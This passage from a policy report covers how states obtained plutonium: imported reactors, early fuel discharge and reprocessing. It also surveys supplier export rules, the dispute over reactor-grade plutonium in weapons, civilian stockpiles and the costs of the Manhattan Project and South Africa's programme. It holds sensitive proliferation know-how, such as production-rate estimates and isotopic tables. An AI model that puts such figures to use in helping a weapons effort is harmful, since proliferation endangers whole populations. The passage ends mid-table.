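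Kemp is therefore probably right about states with a reasonable industrial base and a government that can manage a long project. There are many more of these than in 1960, and export controls are unlikely to stop a determined one. His conclusion is less convincing for weaker states, where making the material has remained slow and has often failed even when the state had the parts. North Korea has kept adding to its plants, including the new halls, under UN sanctions in force since 2006, which shows how ineffective controls can become once a state has learned to make the machines itself.

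## Plutonium from reactors supplied for power and research

In the 1950s and 1960s, a state that wanted plutonium could often get a reactor, the first half of a production system, from a friendly government. Under the American programme Atoms for Peace and similar schemes, countries with nuclear industries sold or gave research reactors to countries without them. Grape and colleagues note that suppliers delivered these reactors ready to run, hoping to discourage recipients from developing enrichment and reprocessing. But a reactor fuelled with natural or low-enriched uranium produces plutonium even if its owner does not intend it to.

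### Why fuel for weapons comes out early

When a uranium-238 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it turns into plutonium-239 within days. The plutonium stays in the fuel, where more neutrons hit it. Some of it splits and adds to the reactor's heat, and some absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240, whose share grows over time. Bomb designers dislike plutonium-240 because it gives off neutrons spontaneously. The Indian physicist Rajaraman adds that plutonium from long irradiation is hotter, more radioactive and harder to handle.

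Weapons-grade plutonium is usually defined as containing less than 7 percent plutonium-240, and reactor-grade plutonium as containing at least 19 percent, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. These limits are conventions. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2010* (2010) describes how Soviet scientists found that their weapons could tolerate more plutonium-240 than they had thought, after which Kurchatov proposed leaving the fuel in the reactor for longer. Whether fully reactor-grade plutonium can be used to make a weapon is a separate dispute.

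An operator who wants weapons-grade plutonium therefore removes the fuel while most of its energy is still unused. This wastes fuel, and more of it has to be reprocessed for each kilogram of plutonium. Removing fuel early is easiest in reactors that use heavy water or graphite, because they can run on natural uranium and some can be refuelled without shutting down. Light-water reactors, the most common type in power stations, have to shut down to refuel, so inspectors would probably notice if an operator did this too often.

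### A gram per megawatt-day

A natural-uranium reactor makes about one gram of plutonium-239 a day for each megawatt of heat, according to a rule of thumb from the physicists Richard Garwin and Georges Charpak, quoted in Milan's *Arithmetic of power and plutonium*. Releasing one megawatt-day of heat requires splitting about a gram of uranium, and for each nucleus that splits, slightly less than one uranium-238 nucleus, on average, turns into plutonium.

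For a research reactor that produces 40 megawatts of heat and runs at the equivalent of full power for 70 percent of the year,

40 MW × 365 days × 0.7 × 1 gram ≈ 10,200 grams, or 10.2 kg a year

This is about 1.3 times the significant quantity of 8 kg, so the reactor would need a little over nine months to make one.

The rule is only approximate. *Indian Military Nuclear Programme* (Subramanian, 2015) estimates that India's 40-megawatt CIRUS reactor could make 6.6 to 10.5 kg a year when running 50 to 80 percent of the time, which works out to 0.9 grams per megawatt-day. The first Soviet production reactor made up to 130–140 grams a day at 170 to 190 megawatts, or about 0.7 to 0.8 grams per megawatt-day.

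| Reactor | Heat output | Plutonium a year at 70 percent | Significant quantities a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yongbyon, North Korea | about 25 MW | 6.4 kg | 0.8 |
| CIRUS, India; Taiwan Research Reactor; Arak, Iran (never finished) | 40 MW | 10.2 kg | 1.3 |
| Dhruva, India | 100 MW | 25.6 kg | 3.2 |
| Dimona, Israel, after possible upgrades | up to 150 MW | 38.3 kg | 4.8 |

The figures refer to heat, but a power station's advertised size is its electrical output, which is about a third as much. The rule also overstates what a normal power reactor yields, because much of the plutonium splits before the fuel comes out.

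### Reprocessing, the second barrier

Fuel removed early contains well under one percent plutonium, so the owner has to process tonnes of it to recover a few kilograms. Governments published the basic chemistry in the 1950s, but the work is difficult because the fuel is intensely radioactive, and staff have to handle it from behind thick concrete walls with remotely operated tools. Once the reprocessing plant has started, nobody can walk in to repair a leaking pipe, so the equipment has to be unusually reliable or remotely replaceable. The operators must also prevent plutonium from collecting anywhere in amounts that could start a chain reaction, and store highly radioactive waste. Some of the gas released, mainly krypton-85, may reveal the plant to outsiders.

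Several programmes that had or nearly had a reactor stalled at reprocessing. Sweden acquired land for a reprocessing plant but never built one. France pulled out of a deal to supply Pakistan with a plant, which Pakistan finished alone only in the early 2000s. Iran had nearly completed its heavy-water reactor at Arak by 2015, but Grape and colleagues found no sign that it had even designed a full-scale plant to reprocess the fuel. They credit reprocessing in Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea to foreign assistance.

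Some of the four countries that accepted help might have managed without it. But buying a reactor was clearly not enough to obtain plutonium, and suppliers who withheld reprocessing denied buyers something that was hard to replace.

### What suppliers sold and what buyers promised

#### India

Canada supplied India's CIRUS reactor, and the United States supplied its heavy water. India promised to use it for peaceful purposes, but nobody inspected it, because international safeguards were just beginning when the parties made the deal. While the reactor was under construction, India designed and built a pilot reprocessing plant called Phoenix, with some American help. By 1964 India had its first weapons-grade plutonium.

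India used plutonium from CIRUS in its first nuclear test in May 1974. It called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and maintained that it had kept its promise. Canada disagreed and ended nuclear cooperation, but India kept the knowledge it had gained and used the CIRUS drawings in building the larger Dhruva reactor, which started up in the 1980s. CIRUS ran until 2010.

India had some plutonium ten years before its test, so production was not the final obstacle. It began theoretical work on explosions only around 1964, and its leaders disagreed about whether to have a bomb at all.

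#### Israel

In the late 1950s, France sold Israel both the heavy-water reactor at Dimona and the plant to extract its plutonium. Norway sold heavy water for the reactor after Israel promised to use it peacefully, and exercised its right of inspection only once. Israel also told the United States that Dimona was for peaceful purposes. American intelligence discovered the project a few years after it began and tended to underestimate its progress through the 1960s.

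#### Taiwan

In 1973 Taiwan started a 40-megawatt heavy-water research reactor that it had bought from Canada. The reactor was similar to CIRUS but was under IAEA inspection. Taiwan also tried to buy a reprocessing plant and built a small reprocessing laboratory, which it dismantled under American pressure in the late 1970s. Its power stations ran on American fuel. At a meeting in 1977, most of the Taiwanese officials present said Taiwan had to accept the American demands because nuclear plants would soon produce half its electricity.

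In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist and CIA informant, left for the United States with evidence that the work had resumed despite the earlier pressure. The Americans made Taiwan close the reactor and shipped most of its used fuel to the United States. Taiwan later accepted an American cooperation agreement in which it gave up making nuclear fuel altogether, as Cleary describes in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*.

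#### North Korea

The Soviet Union supplied North Korea with a small research reactor in the 1960s, but North Korea itself built the reactor that made plutonium for its bombs. It based the reactor on Britain's Calder Hall, whose design Britain had published in the 1950s. The reactor used natural uranium and graphite, so North Korea did not need enriched fuel or heavy water from abroad.

American intelligence noticed the construction in 1982, two years after it started, and the reactor began operating in 1986. North Korea had joined the NPT in 1985, when the Soviet Union offered it power reactors in return, but did not sign a safeguards agreement until 1992. IAEA inspectors then found that the country had separated more plutonium than it admitted, possibly enough for one or two bombs. As with the simple centrifuge, an old design and ordinary industry were enough, and no supplier could threaten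 to cut off the fuel.

### The suppliers change the rules

India's test showed exporters that a promise of peaceful use was not enough. In 1975 seven supplier governments began meeting in London, and in 1978 the Nuclear Suppliers Group published common export guidelines, which are not legally binding. The group now has 48 members, which ask for IAEA safeguards on what they sell and are supposed to be especially reluctant to sell enrichment and reprocessing technology.

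In the 1970s the United States also opposed sales of enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. In each case it stopped at least part of the sale or got stricter safeguards, according to Miller (2017) in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*.

Safeguards at first covered only the items a country had imported, so it could also run an uninspected plant. "Full-scope" safeguards cover all of a country's nuclear material. The United States made them a condition of its exports in 1978, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group did the same in 1992. American agreements also give the United States a say over whether the buyer may reprocess fuel from American-supplied reactors, and a right to demand its exports back if the buyer tests a bomb. Some suppliers take back used fuel, which leaves the buyer nothing to reprocess. Russia agreed to do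 this for Iran's power station at Bushehr. Most countries with power reactors still keep their used fuel, since few suppliers want it.

As far as is publicly known, no state since India has made its first bomb with plutonium from an imported reactor. The new export rules are probably part of the reason, although Pakistan and others were turning to centrifuges anyway. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which had formed in response to India's test, exempted India from its requirement for full-scope safeguards.

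### Fuhrmann and Miller

Political scientists disagree about whether civilian nuclear help spreads nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, found that countries receiving such help were more likely both to start a weapons programme and to finish one, especially if they faced security threats. This was true even of help that looks harmless, such as training scientists. Miller found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to start or finish a weapons programme.

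| | Fuhrmann | Miller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measure of civilian activity | More than 2,000 cooperation agreements between pairs of countries, including those for training and research reactors | Power reactors operating or under construction |
| Main period | 1950 to 2000 | 1954 to 2000 |
| Starting a weapons programme | More likely with help | No significant difference after allowing for wealth and industry |
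| Getting a bomb | More likely with help | 4 of 9 with a power programme, 3 of 8 without |

In Miller's raw figures, countries with a power reactor running or under construction started weapons programmes at a rate of 0.51 percent a year, compared with 0.20 percent for other countries. After allowing for wealth and industrial capacity, a power programme raises the odds of starting a weapons programme by only about 40 percent, which is not statistically significant, while industrial capacity multiplies the odds by about seven.

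These rates rest on only four new weapons programmes in the first group and eleven in the second. If only reactors already in operation count, the first group has a single case, Argentina, and scholars doubt that Argentina wanted a bomb. The comparison of success rates is just as fragile. Miller classifies North Korea as having no power programme, and reclassifying it would change the result to 5 of 10 with a programme and 2 of 7 without. So Miller's data are good evidence against a very large effect, but they cannot rule out a moderate one.

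The authors disagree mostly because they count different things. Miller deliberately excludes CIRUS and the Taiwan Research Reactor, which did not generate electricity, and the scientists who trained on such reactors. Miller reasons that a link between general nuclear know-how and nuclear weapons would be almost true by definition.

Fuhrmann also found a higher risk from agreements about power reactors, but more than twenty countries in that dataset signed such agreements and never began building a power reactor. They include Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria, five of the seven countries that Miller lists as having sought weapons without a power programme. The same countries can therefore be used to support apparently contradictory conclusions. Some governments may also have sought cooperation because they were already interested in a bomb.

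The two findings are compatible if research reactors and training give a country useful skills, while a power programme adds political obstacles. Miller offers evidence of two such obstacles. The first is closer scrutiny. American intelligence underestimated weapons programmes 15 percent of the time when the country also had a power programme and 52 percent of the time when it did not. However, its assessments of countries with power programmes were not significantly more accurate, because it overestimated them more often. The second is dependence on foreign fuel and equipment, which gives suppliers leverage. Canada, for example, threatened to withhold power reactors from South Korea unless it gave up a planned reprocessing plant. Miller's best examples, Japan, Sweden, Taiwan and South Korea, were all allies or friends of the United States, so the threat of losing supplies may work less well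 elsewhere.

Much of this restraint exists because suppliers insisted on it. Miller's results come from decades when the United States usually opposed the spread of enrichment and reprocessing, so they may be a poor guide to what would happen if that opposition ended.

### South Korea and Saudi Arabia

For decades, South Korea has asked for permission to reprocess fuel from its American-supplied reactors. Its current agreement with the United States took effect in November 2015 and runs for twenty years, according to Orta (2026) in *Rethinking the U.S.-South Korea 123 Agreement in a New Strategic Era*. The agreement lets South Korea enrich uranium to less than 20 percent if a joint commission approves.

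American policy changed after a summit in October 2025. The White House announced that it supported "the process that will lead to" civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea and approved South Korean nuclear-powered submarines, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United States pledges support for enrichment, reprocessing, and naval reactors* (2025). Officials held working-group talks in Seoul in June 2026 and promised to set milestones and review progress during the year, according to ROK-US Policy Brief's *Operationalizing U.S.–ROK Nuclear Cooperation* (2026).

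South Korea says it needs reprocessing to manage its nuclear waste and enrichment to supply fuel for the reactors it exports, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Supports South Korean Enrichment, Reprocessing*. Submarines could be a reason to want enrichment, but they do not need plutonium. They also raise a legal problem because the present agreement bars military use of American-supplied nuclear material, as a group of US senators pointed out in a letter released by Senator Edward Markey's office.

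South Korea wants the same rights as Japan, which has advance US consent to reprocess used fuel. That precedent is worrying because Japan has a large stock of separated plutonium. South Korea already has reactors and a large stock of used fuel, so its main technical obstacle to obtaining separated plutonium is the lack of a reprocessing plant. The United States also has less leverage than it had in the 1970s. South Korea now builds reactors for other countries, and its state power company is bidding to build Saudi Arabia's first two.

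Saudi Arabia has no power reactors yet, and its dispute with American critics is mostly about enrichment. Earlier US administrations wanted it to renounce both enrichment and reprocessing, as the United Arab Emirates did in 2009. The agreement it signed with the United States in July 2026 drops this demand, according to the Arms Control Association (2026). After a two-year joint study, the agreement could allow enrichment to 5 percent and later to 20 percent. Reprocessing material covered by the agreement would still need American consent.

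The agreement also does not require the Additional Protocol, which the Nuclear Suppliers Group has generally expected since 2011 of countries buying enrichment or reprocessing technology. A separate safeguards agreement provides for inspections at short notice, but only at sites involved in cooperation with the United States. The Arms Control Association's *Nonproliferation Risks of the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) points out that inspectors would have no right to visit a suspected undeclared site elsewhere in the country. This gap matters more than usual because Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that Saudi Arabia would quickly follow if Iran built a bomb.

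The Trump administration says the agreement contains strong nonproliferation terms. Supporters argue that Russia or China would otherwise sell Saudi Arabia the technology with fewer conditions. The Arms Control Association doubts this, since neither has done so yet and Russia prefers to sell reactors with a lifetime supply of fuel. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) expects the agreement to take effect in December 2026, though the new Congress could obstruct it. President Trump has said it also depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel, but the text contains no such condition.

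## Whether reactor-grade plutonium can make weapons

A typical large power reactor discharges 220 to 270 kg of plutonium a year in its used fuel, according to the National Academies, or about thirty significant quantities. If this plutonium works in a bomb, a country that has separated it from the fuel has already passed the stage that usually takes longest, which makes civilian reprocessing a much greater worry than it would otherwise be. The consultants of 1946 hoped that unwanted isotopes would spoil material for bombs, and specialists still disagree about how much they do.

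### Grades of plutonium

American officials also define the grades by the share of plutonium-239. Weapons-grade plutonium contains about 93 percent or more, fuel-grade contains 80 to 93 percent, and reactor-grade contains less than 80 percent. The National Academies give these typical figures:

| | Weapons-grade | Reactor-grade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium-238 | 0.01 percent | 1.3 percent |
| Plutonium-239 | 93.8 percent | 60.3 percent |
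| Plutonium-240 | 5.8 percent | 24.3 percent |
| Plutonium-241 | 0.13 percent | 5.6 percent |
| Plutonium-242 | 0.02 percent | 5.0 percent |
| Americium-241 | 0.22 percent | 3.5 percent |
| Neutrons per gram per second | 52 | 340 |
| Heat per kilogram | 2.5 watts | 14 watts |
| Gamma dose at the surface of a few kilograms | 0.94 rem an hour | 15 rem an hour |

The extra neutrons, which come mainly from plutonium-240, can start the chain reaction too early, so that the weapon blows itself apart with most of its plutonium unused. About half the heat comes from plutonium-238, although it makes up little more than one percent of the mixture. Much of the radiation comes from americium-241. Plutonium-241 decays into it with a half-life of 14 years, so stored reactor-grade plutonium becomes more dangerous to handle over time.

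### What weapons scientists and officials concluded

Carson Mark headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos from 1947 to 1973 and so knew the classified work. Mark (1993), in *Explosive properties of reactor-grade plutonium*, asked whether terrorists or a state close to having a bomb could get a seriously damaging explosion from the plutonium in ordinary power-reactor fuel. In a passage quoted by CCNR, a Canadian group critical of nuclear power, Mark wrote that even the smallest yields would cause very heavy damage out to a third or half of a mile. The bombs dropped on Japan did so out to about a mile.

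The fullest official statement is the Department of Energy's *Reactor-Grade and Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives* (1997). The department concluded that virtually any mixture of plutonium isotopes can make a weapon, and that the result depends on who is building it:

- A state or group limited to first-generation technology could count on one or a few kilotons, and would probably get much more.
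- States with designs of intermediate sophistication could count on substantially more.
- Advanced nuclear states could make weapons generally comparable to those that use weapons-grade plutonium.

The department did not regard heat as a significant obstacle, even for developing states. It thought radiation would require more shielding and care but would not prevent the work. The only mixture it ruled out was nearly pure plutonium-238, which is too hot.

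The National Academies likewise concluded in 2005 that plutonium of almost any composition is usable. Their parent body, the National Academy of Sciences, had said much the same in 1994. But the 1994 text, reproduced by CCNR, and the department's 1997 text share whole sentences, and both cite the same classified report from the Livermore weapons laboratory. The official case is therefore closer to one judgement published several times than to several independent findings. The people who made that judgement had access to test data that outsiders lack, which is a good reason to take it seriously, but outsiders cannot fully check it.

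### The 1962 test

The United States has tested at least one nuclear device that used reactor-grade plutonium instead of weapons-grade plutonium, underground in Nevada in 1962. The Department of Energy calls the test successful and gives the yield as less than 20 kilotons. Britain had supplied the plutonium under a 1958 defence agreement. The US government declassified the test's existence in July 1977, three months after President Carter had put off commercial reprocessing indefinitely, and released a few more details in 1994. It still withholds the exact yield, the amount of plutonium and its isotopic composition because it thinks this information would help proliferators.

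The missing composition matters because the meaning of "reactor-grade" has changed. In 1962 American officials used the term for anything with more than 7 percent plutonium-240, and they introduced the fuel-grade category only in the 1970s. British reactors then, such as Calder Hall, also irradiated their fuel for much less time than modern power stations do. The test material may therefore have been what Americans now call fuel-grade. The published yield of "less than 20 kilotons" doesn't settle much either, since it covers both a very weak explosion and one as large as the Hiroshima bomb's. The defence analyst Gregory Jones (2013), in *What Was the Pu-240 Content of the Plutonium Used in the U.S.*, finds it ironic that a test which seemed to settle the question has caused some of the most controversy.

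The test is strong evidence that plutonium below weapons-grade can explode, but weaker evidence that plutonium from today's reactors can. The public case that it can depends on physics and on trust in people who have seen the classified calculations.

### The critics and Jones's reply

Bruno Pellaud, a Swiss physicist who ran IAEA safeguards in the 1990s, argued in 2002 that plutonium from ordinary power reactors is not easily made into explosives. He thought plutonium recycled through a reactor as fuel was practically useless for them. Günter Kessler, a German nuclear engineer, calculated that plutonium with enough plutonium-238 would be too hot for a workable weapon. The Department of Energy accepts this in the extreme case but disagrees with Kessler about how much plutonium-238 is enough.

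Other critics come from reactor research. The physicist Alexander DeVolpi calls the concern about reactor-grade plutonium unjustified and the department's account of the 1962 test evasive. George Stanford, writing for The Science Council, called the fear "overblown". He was defending a 2006 American plan to reprocess used fuel while leaving the plutonium mixed with other elements, which would make it useless for weapons "without further processing". That qualification is a large one, because a state with its own chemists could do the further processing.

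In *Reactor-Grade Plutonium and Nuclear Weapons*, Jones (2018) responds to each technical objection. Jones calls heat an outdated worry, denies that radiation or the larger critical mass is a barrier, and argues that stray neutrons do not prevent powerful and reliable weapons. This goes further than the Department of Energy, which expected only advanced nuclear states to make weapons comparable to the usual kind. Jones blames the dispute on a part of the nuclear industry that wants to use plutonium as fuel although it is uneconomical. According to Jones, this group's mistaken belief about the material's use in weapons has made it readily available to states without nuclear weapons.

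Both sides have a stake in the answer. DeVolpi expects sales of surplus weapons material as fuel to bring in billions of dollars, while the centre that published Jones's book campaigns against commercial plutonium. The critics' strongest points are that reactor-grade plutonium is inconvenient and that a beginner could not rely on a large yield, but they have not shown that the material is harmless. The department estimates that a one-kiloton bomb would have about a third of the destructive radius of the Hiroshima bomb, so it would devastate roughly a ninth of the area.

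### Whether a state would choose it

Every state that had built plutonium weapons by 1997 had made weapons-grade plutonium for them. In the 1980s the United States considered spending billions of dollars on a plant to upgrade reactor-grade plutonium, and critics can fairly ask why it would do so if the two grades were equivalent. The department answers that reactor-grade plutonium would require costly remote-controlled factories, expose soldiers to more radiation and perhaps wear out some components sooner. Since the 1980s, American law has also barred the military from using plutonium from commercial reactors.

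These reasons apply to a government that expects to keep a large arsenal for decades. A government that wanted a few weapons in a crisis might accept the drawbacks. Jones maintains that Sweden and Pakistan once planned to use reactor-grade plutonium and that India may be planning to. None of the three is known to have built a weapon with it, and IPFM does not count India's estimated 10 tonnes as directly available for weapons, because India uses it to fuel its first breeder reactor.

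A country with a power reactor could also remove the fuel early. The reactor can then produce as much weapons-grade plutonium in a year as it would normally produce of reactor-grade, or somewhat more. The dispute over whether reactor-grade plutonium is usable in weapons therefore matters most where somebody has already separated it. A government with tonnes of separated plutonium would not have to change how it runs its reactors, which inspectors might notice, or wait to reprocess new fuel, and thieves could not produce a better grade.

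### How safeguards treat it

IAEA rules barely distinguish between grades of plutonium. The significant quantity is the same for all plutonium, except material with more than 80 percent plutonium-238, which is exempt. Pellaud wanted several categories, so that inspectors could concentrate on the riskiest material. This would save effort at an agency short of money, but it would also mean lighter inspections for a country whose plutonium is less convenient for weapons, and the agency would be relying on that country lacking the skill to use it. Uniform rules seem safer while the best evidence is secret, because inspectors cannot know in advance how capable a bomb-maker will be.

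The same argument affected American and Russian plans to dispose of surplus weapons plutonium. In 2016 Russia objected when the United States proposed to dilute its share and bury it. A Rosatom spokesman said that only changing the isotopes was irreversible, which in practice meant irradiating the plutonium in a reactor. *Dealing with Russia's concerns about the isotopics of disposed plutonium* (Lyman and von Hippel, 2016) found little technical merit in this objection, because plutonium that is no longer weapons-grade can still be usable in weapons. Russia suspended the disposal agreement that year and formally left it in October 2025.

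### The civilian stocks

Governments had declared about 379 tonnes of separated plutonium as civilian by the end of 2024, about 5 tonnes more than a year earlier, according to IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026). This is more than 47,000 significant quantities. Only 146 tonnes were under international safeguards, mostly because the biggest owners already have nuclear weapons and need not accept inspections.

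| Owner | Tonnes, end of 2024 | Change in 2024 | Current plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | 116.8 | none | Make it into waste and bury it |
| France | 99.3 | up 3 | Recycle it as reactor fuel |
| Russia | 66.1 | up 1.2 | Burn it in breeder reactors |
| United States | 49.4 | up 0.4 | Offer part of it to companies as fuel |
| Japan | 44.4 | down 0.1 | Recycle it as reactor fuel |

"Civilian" refers to plutonium's declared purpose and is not a reliable guide to its grade. For example, most of the American plutonium classed as civilian is still in weapon components. China has not reported its civilian stock since 2016, when it declared 40.9 kg.

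#### Japan

Japan is the only country without nuclear weapons that owns a large stock of separated plutonium. Its policy since 2018 has been to reduce the stock, but the total did not change in 2025. Japan neither separated any plutonium that year nor loaded any into a reactor, according to the Cabinet Office's *Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026). But the amount in Japan rose from 8.6 to 9.9 tonnes because a French plant turned 1.3 tonnes into mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium oxides, and shipped it to the Takahama power station. Britain and France hold the other 34.5 tonnes.

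Japan's used fuel contains about 201 more tonnes of plutonium. The reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, under construction since 1993, is supposed to separate several tonnes a year, but its owner has repeatedly postponed completion. It was still unfinished in September 2026, according to nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026). Unless Japanese reactors use much more MOX fuel, opening the plant would enlarge the stock that Japan has promised to shrink. The delays have therefore probably limited the stock more than the policy has.

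#### Britain

Britain has the largest civilian stock of plutonium and has decided to dispose of it. From 2011 the government had preferred to make it into MOX fuel. In January 2025 it announced that it would instead immobilise the plutonium, locking it into a stable solid, to put it "beyond reach" (Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, *Plutonium Disposition Strategy*, 2025). The department told Parliament that no British reactor project uses plutonium fuel and that the country's MOX plant had closed in 2011.

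The work has barely begun. IPFM's *A step toward the disposition of UK civilian plutonium* (2025) reports that by December 2025 staff at Sellafield had converted the first of about 400 cans of plutonium residue, and these residues are only a small part of the stock. The main programme needs a processing plant and a store, which the UK government (2025) has yet to approve and build, and a repository in which to bury the result. *What next for UK's nuclear waste disposal plans?* (Cooper, 2026) reports that only parts of west Cumbria are still under consideration and that a repository could open in the 2050s, at a cost of £20 billion to £53 billion. So guards will have to protect separated plutonium at Sellafield for many years.

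#### The United States

American policy has moved in the opposite direction. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the government to stop most of its programme for diluting surplus plutonium and burying it in New Mexico, and to offer the plutonium to industry instead. The Department of Energy (2026) chose five companies, Exodys Energy, Flibe Energy, Oklo, SHINE Technologies and Standard Nuclear, and began negotiating with them over nearly 20 tonnes on 27 May 2026. The companies would pay for the processing plants and submit security plans. nuclear-news' *Nuclear Startups Are in “Advanced Negotiations” to Buy Cold War Plutonium* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the government had never before made weapons-grade plutonium available to private companies.

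The dispute over usability doesn't apply to this plutonium, which came from the weapons programme and which nobody doubts will work. Because the United States already has nuclear weapons, the main dangers are theft during processing and transport and the example set for countries that Washington has spent decades discouraging from using plutonium fuel. Customers are also hard to find. No American reactor is designed for MOX fuel, according to Kovac's *Trump plan to give start-ups plutonium harvested from Cold War–era nuclear weapons* (2026), and the government has already abandoned a MOX fuel plant in South Carolina after spending about $7 billion. In September 2026, a legal group acting for two watchdog organisations demanded a public environmental review of the new plan and gave the government 30 days to respond (South Carolina Environmental Law Project, *Public Interest Groups Warn National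 Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) on Plutonium Giveaway*, 2026).

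## What national programmes cost and how large they were

Electricity customers helped pay for much of the world's civilian plutonium, but a government that wants fissile material only for weapons has to pay for the plants itself. For decades, people used the Manhattan Project to judge what that would cost.

### The Manhattan Project

By the end of 1945 the United States had spent about $1.9 billion on the bomb. That is $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars, and prices have roughly doubled since then. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* breaks down the total, using research for Stephen Schwartz's book *Atomic Audit* (1998).

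| Site or activity | Cost at the time | 1996 dollars | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oak Ridge: K-25 gaseous diffusion plant | $512 million | $5.8 billion | 27 percent |
| Oak Ridge: Y-12 calutron plant | $478 million | $5.5 billion | 25 percent |
| Oak Ridge: everything else | $199 million | $2.3 billion | 11 percent |
| Hanford: plutonium production | $390 million | $4.5 billion | 21 percent |
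| Heavy-water plants | $27 million | $0.3 billion | 1 percent |
| Los Alamos: bomb design | $74 million | $0.8 billion | 4 percent |
| Special materials, general research and overheads | $210 million | $2.4 billion | 11 percent |

Producing fissile material took about 85 percent of the Manhattan Project's spending, more than twenty times as much as the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The K-25 uranium enrichment plant alone cost seven times as much as Los Alamos. About 25,000 people worked on building K-25, which had its own 238-megawatt power station and about 12,000 staff at its wartime peak.

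Haste explains part of this imbalance. In 1942 nobody knew which method would work, so the United States paid for several at once and built heavy-water plants in case the Hanford reactors needed them. Hanford, Los Alamos and the pilot reactor laboratory at Oak Ridge together cost about $490 million. A project using only plutonium might have cost little more than a quarter of the actual total, with about 15 percent of that smaller sum going to design. Later programmes could avoid much of the duplication because they knew which methods worked.

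Even with the duplication, the Manhattan Project cost less than one percent of what the United States spent on the Second World War, and about a third of what it spent on tanks. Few other countries could have afforded the project in the 1940s.

### South Africa's programme

South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then given them up. Its programme is the best documented of the small ones, but the records are poor. Officials shredded most of the classified papers before President F. W. de Klerk revealed the programme in March 1993. *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (Kelley, 2020) reports that the IAEA then lost most of its own notes from that year's visits. Kelley was the only member of the IAEA team with clearance to examine the bomb designs.

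South Africa had plenty of uranium, largely as a by-product of gold mining. The United States trained more than ninety South African scientists and technicians (Horton 1999, *Out of (South) Africa*). In the 1960s the state's Atomic Energy Board worked on both routes to fissile material. It dropped its plutonium-producing power reactor in 1969, partly because the project was taking resources from enrichment.

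South Africa used an enrichment process that was largely its own. It spun uranium hexafluoride and hydrogen at high speed inside a stationary tube, which separated the isotopes much as a centrifuge does but used far more electricity. Construction of a pilot plant, the Y-Plant, began near Pretoria in 1971. Stumpf (1995), who ran the state's Atomic Energy Corporation, writes that the whole plant was operating by March 1977 but produced its first HEU only in January 1978, because enriched uranium built up slowly through the stages. In August 1979 the uranium hexafluoride reacted with the hydrogen and stopped the plant, which produced no more HEU until July 1981. According to the Norwegian defence research institute FFI (2008), the operators never fully solved the problem but learned to manage it.

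ISIS, an American research institute, reports that only three engineers did the early ballistics and theoretical work on South Africa's first bomb, and that by mid-1977 the country's Atomic Energy Board had a complete device except for the HEU. The device needed about 55 kg, nearly two significant quantities, and the Y-Plant did not produce that much until the second half of 1979.

After 1979, weaponisation became the slower part. The government gave the work to Armscor, the state arms company, which wanted bombs that aircraft could carry and that would not go off by accident. Armscor finished a first model in 1982 but did not have a fully qualified bomb until August 1987. Kelley blames a serious safety defect and finds that the programme delivered no usable weapon in the critical years from 1982 to 1988. Stumpf describes steadier progress, with devices following at less than one a year as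 HEU became available. Kelley is more convincing on when the weapons became usable, having examined the designs and had no part in the programme. The shortage of material delayed the first device by about two years, but Armscor needed eight more to produce a dependable weapon.

#### Enrichment and weapons costs

Stumpf put the total cost at less than 680 million rand over ten years, or about $200 million at the 1995 exchange rate, but gave no breakdown. ISIS reports that Armscor's budget for weapons work was about R10 million a year in the early 1980s and R20–25 million a year by the end, and that a late round of new buildings cost R36 million. At those rates, ten years of weapons work plus the buildings would have cost roughly R140–290 million.

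Stumpf's total is so much larger that it presumably includes the Y-Plant. In that case, roughly 60 to 80 percent of the money went to producing HEU. The share may be lower, because this calculation leaves out the design work of the 1970s and Armscor's original factory. Weapons work probably took a larger share of spending than in the Manhattan Project because Armscor spent years on safety and reliability and South Africa built only one small enrichment plant for its bombs.

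Horton mentions a rival estimate of about R7 billion, ten times Stumpf's. The yearly budgets in *The South African nuclear fuel industry* (Auf der Heyde, 1993) add up to about the same amount for the state's entire nuclear establishment from 1971 to early 1993. The higher estimate therefore seems to include all of the state's nuclear spending, even on plants that made fuel for the Koeberg power station near Cape Town. Horton also converts the two totals at a much stronger exchange rate for the rand than Stumpf used, which gives $500 million and $5.1 billion. As a result, published dollar costs for the same six bombs differ by a factor of 25.

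Staff numbers also depend on who is counted. *Nuclear Weapons Technology*, part of a Pentagon list of critical technologies, reports that South Africa built its bombs with no more than 400 people. The University of Pretoria's *Proliferation Risk Assessment of Former Nuclear Explosives/Weapons Program Personnel* (2007) also gives a figure of about 400 over the life of the programme, but excludes the staff of the enrichment corporation. The familiar figure of 400 therefore appears to cover the people who made the weapons but not most of those who enriched the uranium. According to ISIS, only about 20 of the roughly 100 people in Armscor's programme in the early 1980s built the devices.

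### Comparing programmes

The table sets South Africa beside four other national programmes and the imaginary country in Livermore's Nth Country Experiment.

| Programme | Route | Years to a first significant quantity | Staff | Cost in 1996 dollars | Source and quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Both | 3 (1942–45) | About 125,000 at peak | $21.6 billion | Brookings; good on cost |
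| Livermore's imaginary country | Plutonium | Not applicable | Several hundred in the plants | About $280 million to build the plants, $47 million a year to run them | 1960s laboratory estimate; never tested |
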